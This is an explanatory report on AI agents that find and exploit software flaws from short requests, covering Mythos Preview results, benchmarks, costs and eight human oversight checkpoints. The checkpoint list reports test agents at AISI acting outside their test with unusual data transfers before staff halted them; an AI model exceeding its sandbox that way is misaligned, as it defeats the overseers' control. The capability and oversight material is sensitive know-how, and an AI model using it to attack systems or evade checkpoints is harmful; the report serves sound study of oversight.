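# AI agents that find and exploit software flaws from a single instruction, and the human oversight that remains

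## The stages of the work, and where people used to decide

Some mistakes in software let outsiders do things its owner never meant to allow, such as reading other people's mail or taking over a machine. Software makers, governments and criminals all pay people to find these flaws. For decades the work depended on a small number of people with rare skills, who made judgements at nearly every step. Since early 2026, AI models have been able to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and build a working attack on it from a one-paragraph request, without human intervention.

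"No person stepping in" applies only to the work between the request and the answer. A person still chooses the software, supplies the machine and decides what to do with the results. Knowing what experts used to decide for themselves helps in judging how much the remaining human decisions matter.

### Flaws, and the programs that take advantage of them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. It is like a locked front door that opens if you lift the handle while turning it. A programming mistake, a bad setting or an unexpected interaction between two systems can each count as a vulnerability under the definition in *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of such flaws.

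An *exploit* is a program or sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to produce a real effect, such as control of a machine. Many vulnerabilities never get an exploit. A flaw may only let an attacker crash a program, and turning a crash into control is a separate and often harder task.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists. An *N-day* is a vulnerability already made public, often with a fix that many users have not yet installed. An AI model being tested may remember an N-day from its training data rather than discover it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore prefer to test with zero-days, which a model cannot have memorised.

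### What an expert decided at each stage

An expert first picks a program to examine, because many people depend on it, because it has a history of flaws, or because a client is paying to have it tested.

The next stage is permission, which is the main difference between a tester and a criminal hacker, since both use the same techniques. NIST, the US standards institute, divides a penetration test (an attack on a real system with its owner's consent) into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, before any testing, people agree the rules, set goals and get management's written approval. *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Radack, 2008) describes the resulting detailed limits, called "rules of engagement". These rules set the *scope*, meaning the systems and actions that the person giving the task has authorised. Testers can exceed the scope by accident.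 NIST warns, for example, that people scanning for wireless devices may end up scanning a neighbouring organisation.

Once the expert has permission, they read the code, or study how the program behaves if the code is secret, until something looks wrong. Much of the skill is in choosing where to look. A past fix may suggest that the same mistake exists elsewhere, and a dull-looking file may handle data from strangers. Most suspicions turn out to be wrong, so the expert also has to decide when to drop one.

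Confirming a suspected flaw can be as simple as making the program crash on demand, but doing so on a live system is riskier. NIST notes that a scanning tool checks only whether a vulnerability may exist, while a tester who exploits it confirms that it does. NIST considers exploitation the riskiest part of an assessment because it can break the system, and says experienced testers can reduce that risk but not eliminate it. Testers therefore decide what to leave alone. Radack advises, among other things, working outside office hours, using duplicates of the live system and leaving out tests that are likely to bring services down.

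The next stage is judging how serious the flaw is, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. TechTarget's *vulnerability (information technology)* explains that the system gives scores from 0.0 to 10.0, with separate ratings for the flaw itself, the current situation and the organisation's own environment. Somebody has to know what the organisation stands to lose, so the score is less objective than it looks.

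Whether to build an exploit is a separate decision. Developers can often fix a flaw with only a crash to work from. A full exploit settles arguments about how severe the flaw is, but it is dangerous to keep because anyone who gets a copy can use it.

Reporting and repair bring in other people. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports the vulnerability privately to the software's maker and allows time for a repair before publishing it. In CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the maker checks the report, ranks it against everything else in its queue, and prepares and tests a repair. The public then learns of the vulnerability. Finally, whoever runs the software decides when to install the repair. Until they do, the flaw is an N-day that attackers can still use.

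### Agents, and the places where people test them

An *agent* is a model that repeatedly uses tools, sees the results and chooses its next step. If someone asks for a train to Leeds, an ordinary chatbot writes a reply, while an agent opens the timetable, finds the 9.15 full and tries the 9.45. The *harness* (some researchers say "scaffold") is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. In the train example, these include the web browser, the traveller's card details and the list of trains already tried. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction until it stops, whether or not it succeeds. Researchers often launch hundreds of runs and report the ones that worked, so a single success is hard to interpret without the number of failures.

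A *sandbox* is an isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Two kinds of exercise take place inside one. In a *capture-the-flag task*, the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of several machines on which a whole attack can be practised. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test single skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the older tasks represented defensive monitoring poorly. Completing those tasks without setting off alarms is therefore weak evidence that an agent can avoid detection.

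A *cyber classifier* is an automatic filter that blocks requests or outputs judged to be dangerous hacking. Like a bank's fraud system that freezes a customer's card on holiday, it can also block legitimate use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledged this problem in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described the company's new detection for cyber misuse and said that it might block traffic it judged malicious, which would create some difficulty for legitimate researchers.

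### Three degrees of autonomy

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the long-standing practice of grading machines by independence to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. Developers can therefore choose how much autonomy an agent has, however capable it is. They can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run without anyone checking on it.

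Three degrees are enough for security work:

- **A person steers each step.** The model suggests where to look, and the expert decides and acts.
- **A person approves some steps.** The agent plans and works by itself but stops at certain points, for instance before it attacks a live machine.
- **A person gives one instruction and reads the result.** In between, the person can at most watch or switch the agent off.

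The distinction between the second and third degrees is less clear than it seems. Feng and colleagues compare two agents, one that finishes a risky task alone and one that needs a single approval on the way. If the user will always click yes, the two carry much the same risk. Approval reduces the risk only if the person might refuse and the agent stops at the right moments, which requires it to recognise which of its actions are consequential.

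People also disagree about what counts as "autonomous". In 2025 the company XBOW put an AI system at the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and described the system as fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, objected that XBOW's own security team had reviewed the reports before submitting them. On his six-level scale, a system is not fully autonomous if a human can veto its work at any point, and he concluded that no fully autonomous security system existed. Feng and colleagues instead measure autonomy by how much the agent involves its user while it works, so a run with no interruptions ranks near the top whatever happens to the report afterwards. Both measures are reasonable. The clearest approach is to rate the autonomy of the run alone and report separately what people decided before and after it.

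People usually still make some of the decisions. When Carlini, Lucas and colleagues searched for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic released that February, they gave it no custom harness and no special instructions for its tools. But they chose the software (current versions of open-source projects), the machine (a virtual one) and the tools on it. They also chose to look for memory errors, because these are comparatively easy to verify. Someone also decides whether the machine can reach the internet and how many runs to pay for. Afterwards, Anthropic's researchers validated each of the early findings and wrote the fixes by hand, then brought in outside experts as the number of findings grew. People made similar choices around the one-paragraph requests to Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

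The examples so far each involve one task carried out from one request. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026) describes more advanced systems that would conduct whole campaigns, at the level of today's top criminal groups, without meaningful human direction. Finding a flaw in a program on an isolated machine is one part of such a campaign.

### From crash finders to exploit writers

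The first widely used automation was the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge amounts of random input to see what breaks. It finds crashes, but people have to work out what each crash means and whether it matters.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to automate the rest with its Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that later won the successor contest, the competing machines detected, exploited and patched flaws with no human help, but only in simplified programs on a contrived computer architecture. The successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025. It used real open-source software, and the systems had help from large language models. DARPA (2024) reported that at the semifinal in August 2024 the systems found 22 of the flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 15. They also found one real bug in the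 SQLite3 database software.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later reconstructed in *SoK* from the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), wrote that human interaction was "strictly" off limits. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and the resources they needed to build their software. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in 48 scored projects, basing most on old, publicly known flaws (N-days) that they rewrote so that the language models could not recall the answers.

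In the contest, a working repair earned three to six points. Proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, and a crash was enough to prove it. The organisers weighted each submission by how much developer time it would save. No team earned points for taking control of a machine, so the results provide little evidence about exploits.

They say a good deal about finding and repairing:

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
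|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

These are the corrected figures from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which first gave the number of planted flaws as 70. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per task. DARPA also announced 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The systems had patched 12 of these, and outside specialists handled the disclosure.

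In laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws with ordinary fuzzing. Six of the seven finalists also found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which the researchers attribute mostly to the language models. Reliability affected the ranking more than cleverness did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept working. Two strong rivals did worse from midway, probably because a single project filled their disks with about a terabyte of files. Another finalist's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. An engineer might have fixed either problem, but the rules barred engineers from intervening.

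People are harder to remove from the repair stage. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two general repair agents and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and one stopped an image library from crashing but produced wrong colours at the edges. The best contest systems did better, though 16 to 21 per cent of their patches were still wrong. These were 2025 systems, and newer models may well write better patches, but a better model does not by itself fix the weakness in the automatic checks.

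By February 2026 a general-purpose model could find flaws without this purpose-built machinery. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had by then validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found, but the model was still poor at writing exploits. That changed in April with Claude Mythos Preview. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by its ability to turn a flaw into a complete attack.

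### Eight places where a person can still step in

A *human checkpoint* is a point where a person can still approve, correct, refuse or stop the work. Eight checkpoints recur in the evidence on these agents, and this section takes them roughly in the order they arise.

1. **Who gets the model.** Scarce skill used to do some of this gatekeeping. Anthropic says that the expertise needed to find and exploit flaws has dropped dramatically, which leaves more of the job to whoever grants access.
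2. **Authorisation and scope.** Someone with the right to do so names the systems and actions that the agent may touch. A human tester who strays next door may notice the sign on the door. An agent has only what the instruction and the environment tell it.
3. **Network access.** Whoever builds the sandbox decides whether anything inside it can reach the outside world. If the isolation holds, a misunderstanding about scope stays in the sandbox.
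4. **Approval during the run.** The agent pauses and a person says yes or no. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping here, since people who approve all day stop reading.
5. **Live monitoring.** A person, or an automatic monitor that alerts one, follows the agent's actions while it works.
6. **Validation of results.** An expert checks that the flaw is real, that its severity is right and that the repair mends it.
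7. **Disclosure.** People decide whom to tell, when, and how much detail to publish. They also decide how many reports a volunteer maintainer can reasonably receive in a week.
8. **The power to stop.** Someone must have a switch that works and the authority to use it. They must also know that there is something to stop: when test agents at AISI acted outside their test in July 2026, staff halted the evaluations within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported.

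## What developers showed: exploits from a one-paragraph request

The fullest public account of a model turning a short request into a working exploit comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published a technical post on what the model had done over the previous few weeks. Because the post is a demonstration by the model's developer, it is better evidence that the model can produce such exploits than of how often it does.

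### What people did and what the model did

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a machine isolated from the internet and other systems. They started Mythos Preview in Claude Code, the company's ordinary programming harness, gave it a paragraph essentially asking it to find a vulnerability in the program, and then left it to work on its own.

The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong and ran the program to test its guess. It then either reported that it had found nothing or wrote a bug report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce it. Many copies worked in parallel on different parts of the program, after the model had rated which parts to examine first. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which filtered out problems that would affect one user in a million. Human experts then checked the most serious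 reports.

So the model decided where to look and which suspected flaws to drop. People chose the program, isolated the machine, set the budget, and handled the reports after the model had filtered them.

The clearest case is an exploit for FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. The researchers used the same set-up and added a request to write exploits, so they could tell which flaws were most serious. After working through hundreds of files over several hours, the model produced an exploit for a flaw that had been in the file-sharing code for 17 years. The exploit gives an attacker complete control of a server from anywhere on the internet, without logging in. An independent security company had already got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

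Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious, remotely usable flaw and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is probably the most quoted line in the post, but it is an anecdote. The post omits how many engineers tried this and how often the model had produced nothing by morning. The engineers were also professionals at the company that made the model, so they don't represent the general public.

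### The numbers, and what to compare them with

Anthropic ran two tests on both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Lower-severity crashes, about 7,000 entry points | roughly 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers, same entry points | 0 | 10 |

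The 181 Firefox exploits are successful attempts at a much smaller set of flaws, which Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed in the next version. According to a footnote, the target imitated one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox or other outer defences, so none of the 181 would have taken over an ordinary user's computer by itself. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) mistakenly describes the model as having found the flaws itself and turned them into 181 usable attacks. The comparison between the two models, 2 successes against 181, is still hard to dismiss because both faced the same weakened target.

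The second test covered about a thousand open-source projects. Researchers gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes on the lowest two steps as earlier models. It also reached the top step, a complete takeover, ten times, all on fully patched software, while earlier models never did. That is about one takeover per 700 runs, but the test allowed only one run per entry point, and an attacker could make more.

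The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws, or N-days, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The two exploits that the post describes cost under $1,000 and under $2,000, and each took less than a day. The model may have drawn on its memory of published exploits, and in a few cases it referred to other people's write-ups. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws. That argument is reasonable, but in April outsiders could inspect very few of those exploits.

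Anthropic says it did not train the model specifically for any of this, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any developer whose models improve in the same ways should expect a similar ability.

### What it could not do

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer and keeps them apart. A malicious customer could use the flaw to corrupt the host computer's memory and easily crash the host. The model failed to turn the flaw into a working exploit.

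It also failed to break into Linux remotely. Several thousand scans of the kernel found many flaws, some of which an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences stopped every remote attack it tried. Its successful Linux exploits were local, meaning they give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. Carlini and colleagues count nearly a dozen of these, each combining two to four flaws.

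Two of the best-known finds also fall short of a takeover. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets a stranger crash a machine remotely. The 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg also causes a crash, and the researchers think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Both are impressive discoveries because many people and fuzzers (automated testing tools) had already examined the code.

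The model found flaws in every major web browser, and for several of them it built the first stage of an attack by itself. The researchers then worked with it to make the results more serious. One of these joint efforts produced a web page that lets an attacker write to the core of a visitor's operating system. This result is among the most alarming in the post, and it needed the researchers' help, unlike the exploits the model produced overnight from a one-paragraph request.

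### What a flaw costs to find

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000, or under $20 per run on average. The run that found the flaw, which experts had missed for 27 years, cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn against treating $50 as the cost of finding such a flaw, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

A buyer needs to know the expected cost of finding the flaw, which is the cost of one run divided by the chance that it succeeds. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw and each costs $20, the expected cost is $20,000. Someone with $50 could afford two or three average runs, which would give them about a 1 in 400 chance of finding the flaw. Any odds based on a single success are unreliable, because Anthropic may have been lucky or unlucky.

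The same $20,000 also bought several dozen other findings in OpenBSD. If there were forty, each would have cost $500. The cost per finding is more useful to a defender who wants to remove as many flaws as possible, while an attacker who needs one serious flaw has to consider the full amount. Here the full amount bought a way to crash machines but not to control them. It also excludes the researchers' salaries and the cost of the experts who checked the reports, which may well exceed the cost of the runs. The rate for FFmpeg was similar, with several hundred runs costing about $10,000.

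### How far outsiders could check the claims

Anthropic chose which cases to describe, and it concentrated on memory errors, flaws in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. It had good reasons for this focus. A standard detection tool catches these errors automatically, so few false reports get through. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all 112 were real. Most critical software is also written in languages prone to memory errors, and experts have searched the code so thoroughly that the remaining ones are hard to find.

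The best evidence covers the kind of flaw that is easiest to confirm. Mythos Preview also reported many logic flaws, where the program runs without crashing but does something its designers never intended, such as letting a stranger log in as an administrator. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that no tool can confirm those with the same certainty.

The larger difficulty was that readers had to take thousands of findings on trust. Makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws when the post came out, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. That month VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, searched the CVE list, the standard public register of known flaws. It found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one explicitly tied to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organisations.

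Steven Swift, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, argued in SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026) that writing an exploit from a detailed description of a known flaw is different from discovering a flaw, and that older models could already write such exploits. He also pointed out that outsiders could not audit a model they could not use. Both points are fair for the N-day exercise. But his claim that the model could not exploit the Linux flaws it had found itself was true only of remote attacks. The FreeBSD exploit, which Anthropic described in full, also began with a flaw that nobody had given the model.

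The claim of "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws had weaker support. It was extrapolated from 198 reports, for which contracted experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89 per cent of the time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the published findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers.

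### Hashes as a promise of later proof

Anthropic addressed the problem of trust by publishing cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string or to write a different document that gives the same string. A company can therefore publish the string today and the document months later, and anyone can check that the document has not changed in between.

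The April post listed 15 such hashes. They covered exploits for browsers and operating systems, the virtual-machine flaw, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and weaknesses in cryptography libraries (shared code that other programs use for encryption). Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document it was made from within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

A hash shows only that a file existed on a certain date, and Carlini and colleagues themselves note that the file could be empty. Once the file is public, an expert can test whether the exploit works, but the file will not show how many runs failed first or whether a person helped.

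In mid-July the post still listed all 15 hashes and no reveals. By then most of the activity had moved to a separate, much larger ledger that Anthropic opened on 22 May for flaws in open-source software. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each finding first appears only as a hash. When the repair deadline passes, the entry gains a name and a downloadable document, and anyone can check the document by recomputing its hash.

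In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noted in June that the ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws, that it left out the FreeBSD one, and that ten findings had passed the 90-day limit without being revealed. In September he found that the dashboard above the ledger showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger itself showed 202. Anthropic has since corrected some of its figures, and in November it lowered three of its totals after discovering that many findings were duplicates.

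By 2 November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 entries, and Anthropic (2026) listed more than 90 public CVE records from it. They include flaws in the PostgreSQL database, LibreOffice, the Linux kernel and OpenSSL, which protects much of the web's traffic. The FreeBSD flaw is now listed too. This public record is far better than April's, but it mixes findings from Mythos Preview with those from other Claude models, so it does not show what Mythos Preview in particular contributed.

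Three of the named entries look very much like flaws that Anthropic had described without names in April:

- **The virtual-machine flaw.** The ledger lists one in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual-machine software, that lets a customer's machine write to the host's memory. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, thanked Anthropic for reporting it and released a fix. The flaw affected only users who had switched on an optional feature, and no AWS service was exposed.
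- **A way around certificate checks.** In April Anthropic mentioned a critical flaw of this kind in a cryptography library. The ledger lists one in the Botan library, with a severity of high.
- **A second FreeBSD flaw.** The ledger has one that gives a local user full control.

These matches are inferences from the descriptions. The ledger uses a different hash type and document format from the April post, so its entries cannot be used to confirm the original 15.

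After the launch, according to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, another cryptography library, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A fake bank site, for example, would have looked genuine to a visitor. Anthropic reported in May that the maintainers had fixed the flaw.

### Later claims from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

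Anthropic's next demonstration, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), had a tighter design. It tested how quickly models can turn a published fix into an attack on people who have not yet installed it. For each flaw, the model received the fix and some supporting material but had no internet access. An automatic grader accepted an exploit only if it worked on the old version of the software and failed on the fixed one.

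Given 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, wrote two. As in April, the target was the engine without the rest of the browser. Given 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is secret, Mythos Preview again wrote eight exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model produced any Windows exploits.

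The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. This figure is more useful than the $50 for OpenBSD because it divides the cost of the whole exercise by the number of successes. The speed may matter more than the cost, because the median wait between a public fix for the Firefox flaws and the release containing it was 19 days, and ordinary users had no repair to install until then. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14 and got full control through one rated "unlikely".

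Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, puts it far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The review is a useful check on all of these claims because it separates finding flaws from exploiting them.

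It largely agreed with Anthropic on exploits. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's progress in finding flaws. Organisations with access to it reported a surge of vulnerabilities, but they were also searching far harder than before, with up to $100 million of free credit from Anthropic. The widely used data-transfer tool curl is a clearer test, because its maintainers had already scanned it with several other AI tools. Only one of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence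 that the model found more than earlier tools had. So the improvement in April was probably larger in writing exploits than in finding flaws, which older and cheaper models already did well.

OpenAI made similar claims within weeks. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and a security version, GPT-5.5-cyber, on 7 May. Epoch AI's *Data on cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) records that the company described both as capable of advanced security work. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was clearly stronger at exploits than GPT-5.5. Some commentators concluded that GPT-5.5 had already caught up, partly, according to Epoch AI, because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about level with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was still about three months ahead of the trend, so Anthropic's lead was a matter of months.

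Google's published figure is for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, which completed none of the tasks in CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack exercises from the security company Irregular. Mythos Preview later completed 29.2 per cent of them, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro's result doesn't show what Google's current models can do. Cheng and colleagues said in May that they expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to 12 months.

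In July Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found new mathematical attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist forgery by quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the world's most widely used encryption standard. Neither attack threatens systems in use today. Each cost roughly $100,000, and people mostly managed the project, wrote simple prompts and verified the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

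These attacks took much more than a one-paragraph request. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts that Anthropic released. In them, the researchers repeatedly tell the model to aim for something new and worth publishing, and refuse to let it switch to easier targets. They also remark that the models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so don't try. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the answer was correct, according to The Hacker News (2026).

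## What controlled tests measure, and how far agents get

In a controlled test, the tester sets the tasks, tools and budget beforehand, gives several models the same problems, and counts failures as well as successes. Most of Anthropic's demonstrations don't work this way.

Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from three kinds of test. Single tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, show whether a model has a particular skill. In exploit benchmarks, the model is given an N-day (a publicly known flaw) and has to write a working exploit, which tests whether it can get from a crash to control of a machine. Cyber ranges require a whole attack, including planning and recovery from mistakes. Ranges come closest to what a criminal would want from an agent, but they take months to build, and AISI had only two in the spring.

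### Single tasks and the time horizon

AISI sorts its single tasks into four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest, expert level requires ten years' experience or more. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time. The news site gentic.news later reported AISI scores of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. The two published scores for Mythos Preview differ by 4.4 points, so GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is weak evidence that it is better at these tasks.

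AISI also uses its results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes with 80 per cent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model with a horizon of 16 minutes. It should succeed at about four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, regardless of how long the model takes. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

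In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The horizon would grow nearly threefold in a year at the slower rate and nearly sixfold at the faster one. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

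Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by so much that the tasks could no longer measure them properly. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Testers can only locate an 80 per cent horizon with tasks long enough that the model sometimes fails. A model that never fails might have a horizon of 13 hours or of 100. AISI keeps the token limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

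People disagree about whether this was a sudden jump. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says the latest models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a coding benchmark on which researchers in early 2025 forecast the next year's scores fairly accurately. That is decent evidence about coding, but forecasts about hacking have been less accurate. AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

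### Turning known flaws into exploits

*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives the flawed version and the repair, and must build an exploit. Automatic checks test for 16 abilities, grouped into five tiers that range from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker likes inside V8. Epoch AI notes that the usual defences stay switched on.

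Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws, as Cheng and colleagues reported in May. No other model in their comparison reached it, though one other entry on the public leaderboard had done so twice, with a proprietary harness. Each model had six attempts at every flaw, and the count of 21 uses the best result from the six. In three of the attempts, the harness automatically sent extra messages, for instance to encourage a model that was stopping too early, a job a human supervisor might once have done.

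Bugcrowd cites two cases as evidence that Mythos Preview was not just remembering published exploits. The model exploited one flaw that has no public exploit, and for another it used an approach that human experts had dismissed as too complicated. Memory can't easily explain these two cases, but it may have helped with others.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, built a much larger test from 898 known flaws. Each model had two hours per flaw and started with an input that triggers it. To succeed, it had to run code with privileges it should not have had and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Academics designed the benchmark, with help from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. With the optional defences switched off, the results were:

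| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Even the best model failed on more than four flaws in five. Turning on standard defences cut success substantially, but not to zero. The time limit probably lowered the scores, because Mythos Preview used an average of 102 of its 120 minutes per task. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, but it spent only 14 minutes per task, so it seems to have stopped early quite often.

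GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on ExploitGym, or roughly $260 for each of its 120 working exploits when failed attempts are included. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits cost far more, at about $2,000 each, but ExploitGym gives the model more help and switches defences off.

Memory matters less in SCONE-bench, a test from Anthropic and its research partners that uses smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain. For the updated version, Cheng and colleagues chose 12 thefts that became public after every tested model's training data ended. The models had to both find and exploit the flaw in a simulation. Given eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next model. The number of successes is more informative than the dollar total, which depends heavily on a few contracts that held a lot of money.

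GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later in the year, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The gap may come partly from remembered answers and partly from harder flaws, but it is impossible to tell from the two scores alone how much each contributes. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for Mythos Preview in May.

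### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

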